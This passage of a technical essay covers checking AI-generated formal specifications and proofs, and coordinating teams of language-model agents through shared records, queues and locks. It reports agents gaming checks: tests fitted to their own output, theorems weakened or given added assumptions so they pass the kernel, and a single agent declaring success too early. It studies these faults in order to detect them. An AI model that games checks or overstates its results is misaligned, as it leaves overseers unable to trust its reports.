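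Other mismatches involve a single condition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that an AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 on the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the weakness until the system found a trivial proof. In Problem 480, the formal version required *m* ≠ 0 where it should have required *n* ≠ 0.

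The common forms are easy to reproduce with the lift:

- **Placeholder definitions.** A file proves that every lift is `Safe`, but defines `Safe` as `True`.
- **Added assumptions.** The theorem covers only lifts whose door sensor never fails, although the engineer made no such exception.
- **Weakened conclusions.** The engineer asked for doors that stay shut during travel and open on arrival, and the theorem covers only the first half.
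- **Tests fitted to the code.** An agent runs its program, records the output and writes tests that expect that output. If the doors open a second early, the tests require them to open a second early.
- **Conventions of the language.** In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 is also 0. A formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning without any error message.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for faults in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test theorem provers. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections and produced mechanical evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample, for 398 of those warnings. About half of the 398 come from ProverBench, which declared problems as axioms, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing it. The totals also count copies of the same problem more than once, so they are not an error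 rate.

Feedback from a checker mainly improves the properties of a draft that the checker tests. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to formalize and prove 178 problems at postgraduate and research level. With added tools for searching the library and compiling, the share of Claude Code's outputs that compiled rose from 20.2% to 61.8%, but the share that also stated the intended theorem rose only from 2.8% to 11.2%. Of the 110 outputs that compiled, 20 were equivalent to the intended theorem, 20 were provably weaker and five were provably stronger. For the other 65, the tests didn't show that either theorem implied the other.

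### A property that holds because nothing happens

Suppose the engineer also wants every call button to work, and an agent writes "every request is eventually answered" as `G(request -> F answered)`. The part in brackets is false only at a moment when there is a request that is never answered. If the model contains no requests, that part is true at every moment, so the whole formula holds.

An agent could easily write such a model by describing the motor and doors but forgetting the buttons. The model checker would correctly report success, but it would also report success for `G(request -> G !answered)`, which means that no request is ever answered. Logicians call these properties vacuous because they hold only when no request occurs. *LASA* (2025), on checking hardware designs, uses almost the same example, with "grant" in place of "answered".

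The remedy is to run a second check with a stricter formula. Replacing `F answered` with "false" gives `G(request -> false)`, which is the same as `G(!request)`. If the model passes this too, the part about answers had no effect on the original result. If it fails, the counterexample is a run that contains a request, so the part about answers did affect the result. *LASA* gives an upper bound on the computation of roughly one ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula.

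*Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with an efficient version of this test in 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers now run such tests as a standard step. It finds no equivalent for the hand-written test suites that most coding agents have to pass. Every lift program will pass a test file that loops over an empty list of trips, and the agents usually get no warning.

A Lean theorem is vacuous when its assumptions are contradictory, since anything follows from a contradiction. In an early CombiBench problem, one assumption contradicted a fact that Lean could prove in one step. A prover could therefore derive any conclusion without doing any combinatorics.

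A vacuity test doesn't catch every gap of this kind. If the model has a working button on only one of the two floors, requests still occur and the property passes both checks, even though passengers on the other floor can't call the lift.

### Wrong models with matching wrong properties

In the examples so far, carefully reading one text would expose the fault. A fault is harder to spot when agents write both the model and the property from the same misreading, as can happen in SpecMAS.

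In the earlier sentence about the doors, the engineer uses "moves" to mean any movement, including the last metre, when the motor is off and the lift coasts to the floor. One agent reads "moves" as "the motor is running" and writes a model in which `moving` becomes false when the motor cuts out, after which the doors may open. A second agent, working from the same notes, writes `G(moving -> !open)`. The model checker accepts the pair, but the real lift opens its doors while it coasts. If only one agent had misread the sentence, the check might have failed and shown the disagreement.

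Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose ReDeFo, a system with this structure, in *Requirements Development and Formalization for Reliable Code Generation*. An analyst agent expands the user's requirements and draws a diagram of the system's states. A formalizer turns the expanded requirements into temporal logic and into conditions on individual C functions. A coder writes the program, then runs the model checker NuSMV on the diagram and the program analyzer Frama-C on the functions. If the analyst misunderstands the user, the same error reaches the diagram, the formulas and the code.

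Lu and colleagues, who propose ReDeFo, acknowledge that verified code is still wrong if the specification doesn't capture what the user intended, and they want human experts to answer the agents' questions during the process. Their one example, software that points a spacecraft at the sun, shows the intermediate documents but has no measured results, so ReDeFo is evidence of how builders design such systems but doesn't show how often the design works.

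In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that models fill gaps without saying so. They took 85 pairs of informal and Lean statements and removed the surrounding text, so that the Lean version was right on one reasonable reading and wrong on another. The correct verdict was "undecidable", which GPT-6 Astra gave only 28.2% of the time. In 52 of the 85 cases, the model judged both readings correctly when the text spelled them out, but gave a definite verdict in all three attempts when it didn't. The model evidently understood both readings but did not notice that it had chosen between them. Two agents may or may not choose the same reading, but a group can't rely on either to point out the ambiguity.

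### An audit of kernel-accepted mathematics

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the faithfulness gap across a whole book. Their agents translated J. C. Butcher's *Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations* into Lean. They had to build much of the theory themselves because Mathlib, Lean's main library, covers very little of the subject.

A script runs the project in cycles, with four roles:

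- The planner reads the remaining gaps, recent results and open problems, and writes instructions for the cycle.
- The worker edits the Lean files. It states a theorem in full, puts the placeholder `sorry` wherever a proof is missing, and then tries to replace the placeholders one by one.
- The evaluator reads the changes, scores progress from −2 to 2, names the current obstacle and recommends a next step.
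- The consultant offers advice only after at least four cycles in a row without a positive score.

The agents have no memory of earlier cycles, so they communicate through files in a shared repository. The script fixes the order of the calls, but the planner decides what the worker does, so the planner is close to a controller.

The script also enforces several rules regardless of the evaluator's score. Changed files must compile before the worker can commit them, and the changes must stay within the scope set by the planner. The total number of `sorry` placeholders may rise only occasionally, and each increase needs a written reason.

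These rules protect against unfinished proofs but not wrong statements. A worker that can't fill a gap can satisfy every rule by proving an easier theorem, for instance one that assumes the missing fact. Theorem 514A looks like a case of this. Its Lean version assumes a bound on a matrix norm (`h_norm_obligation`) that the book does not assume.

After 388 cycles, the agents had fully proved 84 of the book's 175 statements and stated another 12 with gaps in their proofs. (In a separate count, the paper reports no gaps left in the repository, which is inconsistent with the 12.) The audit then compared 95 Lean statements with the book, ignoring the proofs.

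It did so in two ways. In the direct comparison, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the book's statement, the prose around it and the Lean statement, then judged whether the Lean statement implied the book's and whether the book's implied the Lean one. If both implications held, the translation counted as faithful. If only the Lean statement implied the book's, the translation counted as stronger than the book, which is acceptable. If the Lean statement didn't imply the book's, the translation counted as divergent, unless several Lean theorems together covered the book's cases.

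In the other comparison, DeepSeek translated the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical English without seeing the book. A model from a different family, gpt-oss-120b, then compared the translation with the original.

| Comparison | Faithful | Stronger | Divergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 51 | 4 | 40 |
| By back-translation | 44 | 13 | 38 |

The headline figure is the 42% of statements that the direct judge found divergent. The two methods give similar totals, but they agreed on only 69 of the 95 statements (72.6%). These figures imply that both methods rejected 26 statements and at least one rejected 52. The share of divergent statements could therefore be as low as 27% or as high as 55%, depending on whether both methods must reject a statement or only one.

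Two of the paper's authors who know Lean regraded 20 of the direct judge's verdicts. They agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten rejections. In both disputed cases, the judge had misread a Mathlib convention. In one, the book calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, and the judge mistook that for an extra assumption. If eight in ten rejections are right overall, about a third of the 95 statements are divergent, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only ten regraded rejections.

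The confirmed faults are substantial. One definition in the book introduces three quantities, but the Lean version defines only one of them. Theorem 550A concerns matrices of any size, but the agents proved seven separate theorems for sizes one to seven. They also added two assumptions to Theorem 520B. None of these faults breaks a rule that Lean's kernel checks.

The direct judge also rejected 18% of 1,438 statements from the algebraic combinatorics textbook that Gloeckle and colleagues formalized, where reviewer agents had approved each change. Meek and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower because Mathlib covers that subject better. This may be right, but the agents, books and working methods also differed. A third project, M2F, had a 25% rejection rate, which is not very informative because the audit mostly compared its Lean code with descriptions that M2F itself had generated.

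The audit's other two measures concern reuse. Only 2% of the numerical-analysis proofs repeated something that a single Mathlib result already gives. In 16 of the 33 cases where the book used one result to prove another, the Lean code named the earlier result. The missing links are weak evidence of duplication, since most of those the team inspected had a harmless explanation, such as a library lemma that served the same purpose.

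### How well tests of faithfulness work

The easiest test is to ask a language model whether the formal text matches the source, but its accuracy depends heavily on the material. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports that CriticLean, a model trained for this task, was right 83% and 86% of the time on two existing test sets, but 75% of the time on statements from graduate textbooks. GPT-5.2 reached 80% on those statements and 86% on definitions, helped by a prompt with examples from the same collection.

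The type of error also matters. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit of Lean problem collections, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. Its reports are useful for deciding what a person should read first. If they were used as the acceptance test in an automatic loop, the reviser would try to fix many faults that do not exist.

Newer models are much better at judging whether an item is faithful overall. With the full context, GPT-6 Astra reached 93.1% in the tests by Feng and colleagues, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it located every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. On items with two defects, it found exactly one 68% of the time, against the 48% expected if it detected each independently. A reviser that depends on such a checker may fix the defect it reports and leave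 the other. Repeating the check still leaves many defects undetected. On average, the tested models missed nearly two thirds of defects in all three attempts.

Back-translation makes the comparison easier for people who can't read the formal language, and a translator that hasn't seen the source can't repeat it. The accuracy of back-translation in the numerical-analysis audit is unknown, because the experts regraded only the direct judge's verdicts. The translator can also introduce errors, such as making an odd condition sound normal, or describing a definition by its name and missing that the definition is a placeholder.

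A further option is to have someone formalize the source again, independently, and ask Lean to prove the two versions equivalent. If the proof succeeds, any remaining error must be in both. Han and colleagues tested an automatic equivalence prover, BEq+, against the verdicts of two mathematicians, with these results on outputs that compiled:

| Test | Accepted outputs that were right | Right outputs that the test accepted |
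|---|---|---|
| The output compiles | 17.8% | 100% |
| Majority of nine language-model verdicts | 23.5% | 9.3% |
| BEq+ proves it equivalent to a reference version | 40.0% | 18.6% |
| Shadow theorems | 100% | 93.0% |

BEq+ missed most of the correct outputs because it often failed to prove that statements written in different styles were equivalent. It also accepted incorrect ones, since it compares only the final theorems, not the definitions they depend on.

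The team's own method, shadow theorems, breaks the intended theorem into simpler consequences that together are equivalent to it. If the theorem states that the doors stay shut during travel and open on arrival, each of those two claims could be a shadow. Lean tests whether the agent's theorem implies each consequence, and whether the consequences together imply the agent's theorem. The method gives excellent results but needs a correct reference version before it can start, so it is good for grading agents on known problems but of little use to agents formalizing a text for the first time.

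Deliberate mutation needs no reference. The tester damages one part and sees whether the check's result changes. If an agent alters the lift's model so that the doors can open between floors, `G(moving -> !open)` should fail. If it still passes, the formula does not constrain the doors as intended. The vacuity test above mutates the formula instead of the model. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* applies the idea to the theorems in Alpöge's release by removing one clause at a time. In two of the three statements about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the Riemann zeta function, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros that would otherwise make the statement false. The clause is therefore needed, but no mutation can reveal a requirement that the author left out.

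People remain the final judges of what a statement means, but formal proof greatly reduces how much they have to read. On lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, reviewers examine each new problem, and a program called Comparator verifies the solutions. When Nguyễn (2025) announced Aristotle's proof on the Lean community's chat, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied within the hour that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the statement.

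The Riemann proof had the same division of labour. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement, so nobody had to read its 17 million lines to certify the result.

Reading only the statements is much less work, but experts still make mistakes. Feng and colleagues cite a linear-algebra theorem about real and complex spaces. An expert-curated collection had formalized it only for complex spaces, and experts later corrected the error. Auditors can also fault a correct statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a Lean exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. The theorem holds in every vector space given the axiom of choice,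 which Lean includes, so the Lean version is a sound generalization.

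## Dividing work through queues and shared records

Suppose an engineer has twelve sentences describing a lift's requirements and wants four agents to translate them into temporal logic without a controller. The agents need a way to decide which agent takes each sentence and to share what they learn, such as which variable names the others must use. Builders have four methods for this, and many systems combine them.

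| Method | Who writes | Who reads | What an agent waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed relay | Each agent, for the next in line | Only the next in line | The agent before it |
| Rounds of messages | Every agent, to every other | Every agent reads every message | The slowest agent in the round |
| Shared record | Any agent adds entries | Any agent, whenever it likes | Nothing, unless it needs an entry that does not exist yet |
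| Task queue | A script or an agent lists the tasks, and agents mark the ones they take | Agents looking for work | A free task whose prerequisites are ready |

### Relays and rounds of messages

The draft-check-revise loop is a relay, so only one of its three agents can work at a time when there is a single sentence to process. With all twelve sentences, the drafter can start on the second while the checker reads the first formula, and the slowest stage limits the overall speed. If drafting and revising take a minute each, checking takes three, and every formula goes through each stage once, the last formula comes out after 38 minutes. One agent doing everything would need 60 minutes, so using three saves only a little over a third of the time. A relay is also fragile. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* that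 when a design fixes each agent's role and successor in advance, losing one agent can bring down the whole system.

Agents that exchange messages in rounds can all work at once. In each round, every agent sends its latest work to all the others, so *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1) messages. No agent can begin the next round until the slowest has finished the current one.

How much time this wastes depends on how much the agents' speeds vary. Suppose finishing times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, so most steps are short and a few are very long. With four agents, the first finishes after a quarter of a minute on average. Under this distribution, how long an agent has already worked doesn't affect how much longer it will take, so the average waits for the next three finishes are a third of a minute, half a minute and one minute. The round therefore lasts 1/4 + 1/3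 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.08 minutes on average. Each agent works for an average of one minute per round, so it is busy about 48% of the time.

| Agents | Messages per round | Average length of a round | Share of time an agent is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 minutes | 67% |
| 4 | 12 | 2.08 minutes | 48% |
| 8 | 56 | 2.72 minutes | 37% |
| 16 | 240 | 3.38 minutes | 30% |

The exponential assumption is pessimistic. If step times are instead uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5 minutes, a round with four agents lasts 1.3 minutes on average, and the agents are busy 77% of the time.

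Waiting takes time, and reading uses computation. Qi and colleagues ran a debate among copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on questions whose evidence is scattered across a large collection of web documents. Going from two agents to sixteen raised the computation per question from 5.6 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to 48.5 million, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

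Some steps require a joint decision, and a system can have its agents meet only for those. In *CoAct*, a 2026 design, agents write to a shared memory and use tools independently as long as the tools change nothing. They decide together only before an action that alters the state of the task.

### The blackboard and its descendants

The shared record goes back to speech recognition in the 1970s. Carnegie Mellon University's first system, Hearsay-I, dates from 1971–72 and had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words (Erman and Lesser, *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*). Its successor, Hearsay-II, had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980, *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*).

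Hearsay-II consisted of independent programs, called "knowledge sources", and a common database, called the "blackboard". The programs wrote guesses on the blackboard instead of calling each other by name. These guesses were at several levels, from segments of sound through syllables and words to whole phrases. Each program had a condition and an action. For example, when one program added a syllable, this met the condition of a second program, which looked up words containing that syllable and added them. A third rated every new guess.

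A single utterance could set off far more actions than the computer could run, so a scheduler chose what to do next. It gave every waiting action a priority based on how promising the guesses behind it were, then ran the highest-priority one. The blackboard removed direct messages between the programs, but the scheduler remained a central point of control. Because the scheduler was an ordinary program doing arithmetic, its closest equivalent today is a fixed script rather than a controller agent.

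Linda, a programming model that Gelernter described in 1985, later generalized the idea by letting processes leave data in a common space where others find it by its content. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Linda as an early case of producers and consumers that cooperate without naming each other. Language-model agents with a shared record work in much the same way, except that each agent decides when to read the record and what to do.

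A shared record removes the wait at the end of each round, since an agent can read whatever is there and continue. It also reduces writing, because sixteen agents post 16 entries per round instead of sending one another 240 messages. But if each agent reads all the entries from the other fifteen, there are still 240 readings.

Qi and colleagues designed ScaleMAS to limit how much agents have to read. Agents publish short messages to a shared store, each with references to the earlier messages it builds on. Other agents search the store, and each search returns at most a fixed number of results, however large the store grows. The system ranks results by their match with the search words plus a citation score. This score rises when later messages cite a message and decays over time, so unused messages fall in the ranking. With eight agents, dropping the citation score cut accuracy on the web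 questions from 60.0% to 40.8%, no better than ordering the matching messages at random.

In the same experiments, seven working agents scored 19.4% on a task of finding contradictions in software documentation, and adding an eighth that failed at every step left the score unchanged. The working agents did not have to wait for the broken one, and it published nothing to the record that could mislead them. An agent that keeps publishing wrong results would be a harder test.

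### Queues and exclusive claims

Agents can read a shared record to see what others have found, but two agents may still start on the same sentence. A queue prevents this by having each agent publicly claim a task before starting it. Each claim must be exclusive, so the store has to check that a task is free and mark it as claimed in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could both see the task as free and both claim it.

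A queue also reduces waiting compared with fixed shares. If four agents process the twelve lift sentences, and the time for each sentence is exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, the job would take three minutes on average with perfect sharing.

| How the four agents divide twelve sentences | Average time | Share of time an agent is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, with one sentence each per round | 6.25 minutes | 48% |
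| Three sentences each, fixed in advance | 4.89 minutes | 61% |
| A queue, from which each agent takes the next sentence when free | 4.08 minutes | 73% |

When an agent claims a sentence that takes a long time, only that sentence is delayed, because the other agents take the rest from the queue. Some time is still lost at the end, when the queue is empty and some agents have nothing left to claim.

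This calculation assumes that claiming adds no overhead and that the sentences don't depend on one another. In practice the order of the last two rows can reverse. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on 20 small programming tasks. In one experiment the experimenters assigned the tasks beforehand, and in the other the agents picked their own while exchanging messages. The median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when tasks were assigned, but 0.88 times as fast when agents picked their own.

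As expected, the slowest agent was closer to the average when agents chose their own tasks, with a median gap of 1.42 seconds within a round, against 2.64 seconds when tasks were fixed. Other problems outweighed this benefit. The self-organizing teams sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything. They had no clear protocol for assigning tasks, so agents overwrote each other's files or began tasks whose prerequisites did not exist yet. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with fixed tasks.

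Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned tasks centralized, but no agent directed the others in either experiment. The experiments compared a division of labour fixed in advance with one that agents negotiated in conversation. They provide little evidence about a queue with exclusive claims, which replaces most of that conversation with a single command.

Dependencies between tasks limit the speedup from every method. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, Amdahl's law caps the speedup from *s* agents at 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With five agents, the limit is about 3.6 when 90% of the work is parallel and only 1.2 when 20% is. Work on twelve separate lift sentences is nearly all parallel, but a proof in which each lemma needs the one before is nearly all serial, however the queue is designed.

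### How DeLM combines a record with a queue

DeLM (Decentralized Language Models), from Stanford University, uses both a shared record and a queue. In June 2026, Mao and Mirhoseini (2026) described the first of its two versions in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) then reworked the design and the experiments under the same title. The later version is meant to remove "bubbles", the time agents spend waiting for others or redoing a peer's work.

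Suppose agents A and B have to write the lift's control program. Each works in its own container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the files, and their only connection is a shared board that both can read from the start. A looks at the task, reserves one part for itself, such as the motor logic, and queues a separate part, such as the door timing. If A can't yet see how to split the work, it posts the unsolved dependency so that B can help. If A stops before doing either, B takes over. After this first handoff, A has no special role, and both agents can add and claim tasks.

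The first agent to claim a task gets it, and if another agent then tries to claim it, the board returns the first agent's name. An agent can hold only one unfinished claim at a time. It can also create and claim a task in one step, so that no other agent can take it in between. The board blocks duplicate tasks by comparing their titles, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. But it doesn't catch the same job under different titles, such as "door timing" and "delay before closing". The agents' instructions warn about such overlaps, and the agents have to spot them themselves.

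Agents post finished tasks on the board with a short summary. They can also post a FACT, which is a finding that observations support, or a FAIL, which is an approach or hypothesis that evidence contradicts. Each note includes its scope and the evidence for it. For example, B might post a FAIL that the doors close too early if the program relies on the sensor's first signal, along with the test that showed this. A then knows not to rely on that signal in the motor logic.

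Later entries never overwrite earlier ones. An agent that finds a mistake in published work posts a correction as a new entry, and finished tasks stay closed. Before submitting, every agent has to read the board and deal with any correction that affects its own solution.

The board also shows whether each peer is starting, running or finished, along with its current task and a one-line status. An agent that needs something only a peer can supply may wait up to 25 seconds at a time, and the wait ends early if the peer publishes something or stops. If a peer stops with a task unfinished, its claim stays on the board, but the other agent may do the work anyway. An abandoned claim therefore doesn't block the work, as it could under a stricter lock.

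Entries in the main record refer to saved copies of files instead of containing the files themselves. Each copy preserves the files as they were at publication, even if their author continues editing. Another agent can inspect the saved files with the `expand` command or copy them into its own workspace with `apply`, which fails if it would overwrite local changes that the system can't account for. This keeps the record short enough to read in full, and only agents that need a file have to read it.

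Finally, each agent submits a complete solution from its own workspace. Nobody merges the work, so DeLM avoids the kind of merge queue that delayed the textbook project of Gloeckle and colleagues. However, every agent must assemble the whole program, and the user receives several answers that may differ.

### What DeLM's first version gained

In the June version, another language model compared each note with the evidence behind it before the note entered the record, and rejected anything unsupported. In the later version, agents publish notes directly, without this check.

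Mao and Mirhoseini tested the first version on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software with tests that check the fixes. They compared it with mini-SWE-agent, a single agent that runs in a simple loop, and with a parallel variant of AOrchestra, in which a controller creates workers and combines their results. Single agents made four separate attempts at each bug, while DeLM's attempts ran in parallel and shared a record.

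| Model and system | Average attempt succeeds | At least one of four succeeds | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, single agent | 54.7% | 75.1% | $0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, controller | 56.4% | 71.8% | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, DeLM | 65.7% | 77.4% | $0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single agent | 76.9% | 81.7% | $0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controller | 75.2% | 79.7% | $0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, DeLM | 78.0% | 82.5% | $0.63 |

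With Gemini 3 Flash, sharing halved the cost and raised the average score per attempt by 11 points compared with the single agent. With Opus 4.6, a stronger model, sharing raised the average by about one point and did not reduce the cost.

The third column matters more for formal outputs because one success in four attempts is enough if a reliable checker can pick out the correct draft, as a proof kernel can for a fixed theorem. By that measure, DeLM's lead over separate attempts was only 2.3 points with Gemini and 0.8 with Opus. Most of the gain came from making attempts more reliable on tasks that some separate attempt would have solved anyway.

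The logs show how the savings arise. In one task, a Python library printed one-element tuples without the required comma. One agent changed the code that prints tuples, the obvious place to look, saw no effect and recorded this. A second agent read the entry, skipped that code and found the fault in a separate function. Sharing cut the cost of this task from about 40 cents to 12.5 cents. In another case, a worker under AOrchestra's controller found that combining several database filters would break certain searches. The controller passed this on as a trade-off rather than a warning, and the run failed. DeLM's agents read the original warning and followed it. These selected examples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

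Mao and Mirhoseini also measured what the parts of the design contribute, using 125 questions that each require reading several long documents. With GPT-5.4, DeLM answered 60.1% correctly, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs. The best competing system, Claude Code, reached 54.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Changing one component at a time gave these results:

| Version of DeLM | Correct answers |
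|---|---|
| Complete | 60.1% |
| No check before an entry joins the record | 55.2% |
| No middle layer of summaries between short notes and full text | 57.7% |
| Notes of about 50 tokens instead of 100 | 58.3% |
| Notes of about 150 tokens | 60.3% |

Without the check, DeLM lost nearly all of its lead. In a question about two court cases, an agent reported that a court had cut damages from $3 billion to $1 billion. The summary it cited gave no amounts, so the checker rejected the entry and the agent removed the figures. If the entry had been accepted, every other agent could have read the figures as established. Using a stronger model to write the notes barely changed the results, which ranged from 59.9% to 60.4% across three models of very different cost.

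A record in ordinary language is less suited to tasks that require exactness. On OOLONG, a benchmark that requires exact counting and filtering over many entries, DeLM scored 53.3% and a system that processes the text with programs scored 56.0%. Combining the two gave 64.0%, at a lower cost than either. Agents that share formal definitions also need exactness, which is a reason to pass the files themselves instead of descriptions of them.

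### Two agents, four agents and shared defects

The later version targets long tasks, because a single agent often finishes short ones before coordination can help. Mao and colleagues selected ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and ten from DeepSWE v1.1, which tests changes to existing software. They based the selection on how long GPT-6 Astra took in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Terminal-Bench tasks had to take between 15 minutes and an hour, and DeepSWE tasks at least ten minutes. The selected tasks averaged 26.9 and 16.6 minutes, respectively. Each test ran three times, with GPT-6 Astra and with Claude Opus 5.5.

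On Terminal-Bench, two DeLM agents raised accuracy from 71.7% to 85.0% with one model and from 81.7% to 93.3% with the other. Accuracy is the share of all submissions that are correct, so submitting two answers does not in itself raise a pair's score. Mao and colleagues report that DeLM was faster and more accurate than Codex, Claude Code, the subagents built into each, and AOrchestra in every setting. Its largest gain over the strongest competitor was 17.5 points. At its fastest, DeLM finished 2.49 times as quickly as the agent software it runs on. In another test, agents had 120 minutes to rebuild programs from scratch, and the share of tests passed was up to 19.9 points higher for DeLM's programs than for Claude Code's.

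Two submissions per task in each of three runs make 60 submissions across the ten tasks, so the two Terminal-Bench gains amount to about eight and seven more correct submissions. Differences of that size would be roughly two standard errors if all submissions were independent, but the two agents share work and the three runs repeat the same tasks. Using the same tasks for both sides of the comparison removes some of the noise, and other benchmarks also show gains. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

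Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a lower cost per submission sometimes comes with a higher cost per task. If a pair of agents uses 1.5 times the computation of a single agent and produces two submissions, each submission costs 25% less, but the user pays 50% more for the task. The extra expense is worthwhile only if the user values the time saved or can use the second answer.

Four agents were faster than two but less accurate. Mao and colleagues explain that a defect in shared work can reach several submissions. Suppose B publishes door-timing code that fails when someone presses a button during closing, and the other three agents copy it with `apply`. All four programs then contain the fault, even though each agent submits its own. If each agent had written its own timing code, some would probably have avoided the fault.

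However, copying alone doesn't lower the average. If every agent is equally likely to write faulty timing code, a given program is equally likely to contain the fault whether its agent wrote the code or borrowed it, though copying makes the programs fail together. The average falls only if borrowed parts fit together less well than parts by one author, or if agents check them less carefully. DeLM's rules make less careful checking plausible. To save time, they forbid separate tasks for testing or review, and under them, adopting a peer's work is not in itself a reason to repeat a check. Agents must still have evidence that applies to their own final program, but four agents can all rely on one test that missed the fault.

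The choice of tasks limits how far the results extend. The DeLM evaluation deliberately uses long tasks, but most everyday requests are shorter. Tasks were also selected by how long Codex took on them, which could slightly bias the speed comparison in DeLM's favor if some were slow for Codex by chance. All the main tests involve software or terminal work, and none requires writing a proof.

Qi and colleagues compared DeLM with their own system, ScaleMAS, on FATE-M, a set of algebra problems that require complete Lean 4 proofs, using Qwen3.5-9B. DeLM did worse with 128 agents than with eight. ScaleMAS rose from 24.0% with one agent to 56.0% with sixteen, then levelled off just below 60%. Qi and colleagues attribute DeLM's decline to the record that every agent must read, which grows with the number of agents. They also found that DeLM scored below 1% on the documentation task when one agent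 failed permanently, perhaps because the failure affected the step that divides up the work. Both results come from the designers of a rival system, who used a much weaker model and cite only DeLM's June version, so the results may not apply to the later version.

For proofs, even a well-organized record only modestly improved the results of separate agents. Four agents working alone solved 36.0% of the FATE-M problems. They solved 38.0% when each kept its notes in a private ScaleMAS store, and 42.0% when they could read one another's notes.

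## Lock failures, duplicated work and tasks nobody takes on

DeLM's tests used a few agents for two hours at most. Two projects from early 2026 each ran a larger group of equal agents for much longer on a single big program. Both relied on locks, which reserve something for one agent at a time. One group produced a working C compiler. In the other, twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, and the builder abandoned the design.

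### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

Carlini had 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, write a C compiler without internet access. Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository and claimed tasks by creating lock files with names such as `parse_if_statement.txt`. When an agent finished a task, it merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed the result to the shared repository and deleted its lock file. A new agent with no memory of that session then took its place.

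For most of the project, the work was easy to divide. The compiler had to pass large test suites, and while many independent tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Having 16 agents didn't help because compiling the kernel was one giant task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini doesn't say why the lock files failed to prevent this. They reserve a task by its name, so agents may have claimed tasks with different names that led to the same bug. DeLM's queue similarly doesn't detect when the same job is listed under two titles.

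The solution was to use GCC, an established C compiler that already handles the kernel. A new test program compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If the kernel failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested again, which narrowed down the fault. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search that repeatedly shrank the failing set.

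After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written 100,000 lines at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build Linux for three families of processor, but it has several defects:

- On x86 machines, Linux needs some 16-bit code to start. The compiler's version came to over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so it passes this step to GCC.
- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiled code into a runnable file, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
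- It can't build every program.
- With all its optimizations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of them off.
- Its own source code is reasonable but well below the standard of an expert.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He takes this as a sign that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model. The breakage could also come from how the agents shared the work, but we can't tell without a single-agent run to compare.

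### Twenty agents and one coordination file

Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming editor, tried to build a web browser. It began with a single agent, which lost track of what it was doing and often declared success far too early. Lin described the company's first attempt with a group of agents in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). The agents had equal status and shared one file that listed what each was doing. Each agent checked the file, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it.

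Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it. Some tried to take a lock they already held, and others changed the file without locking it. More prompting did not help. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's later account, gives the figure as one to three.

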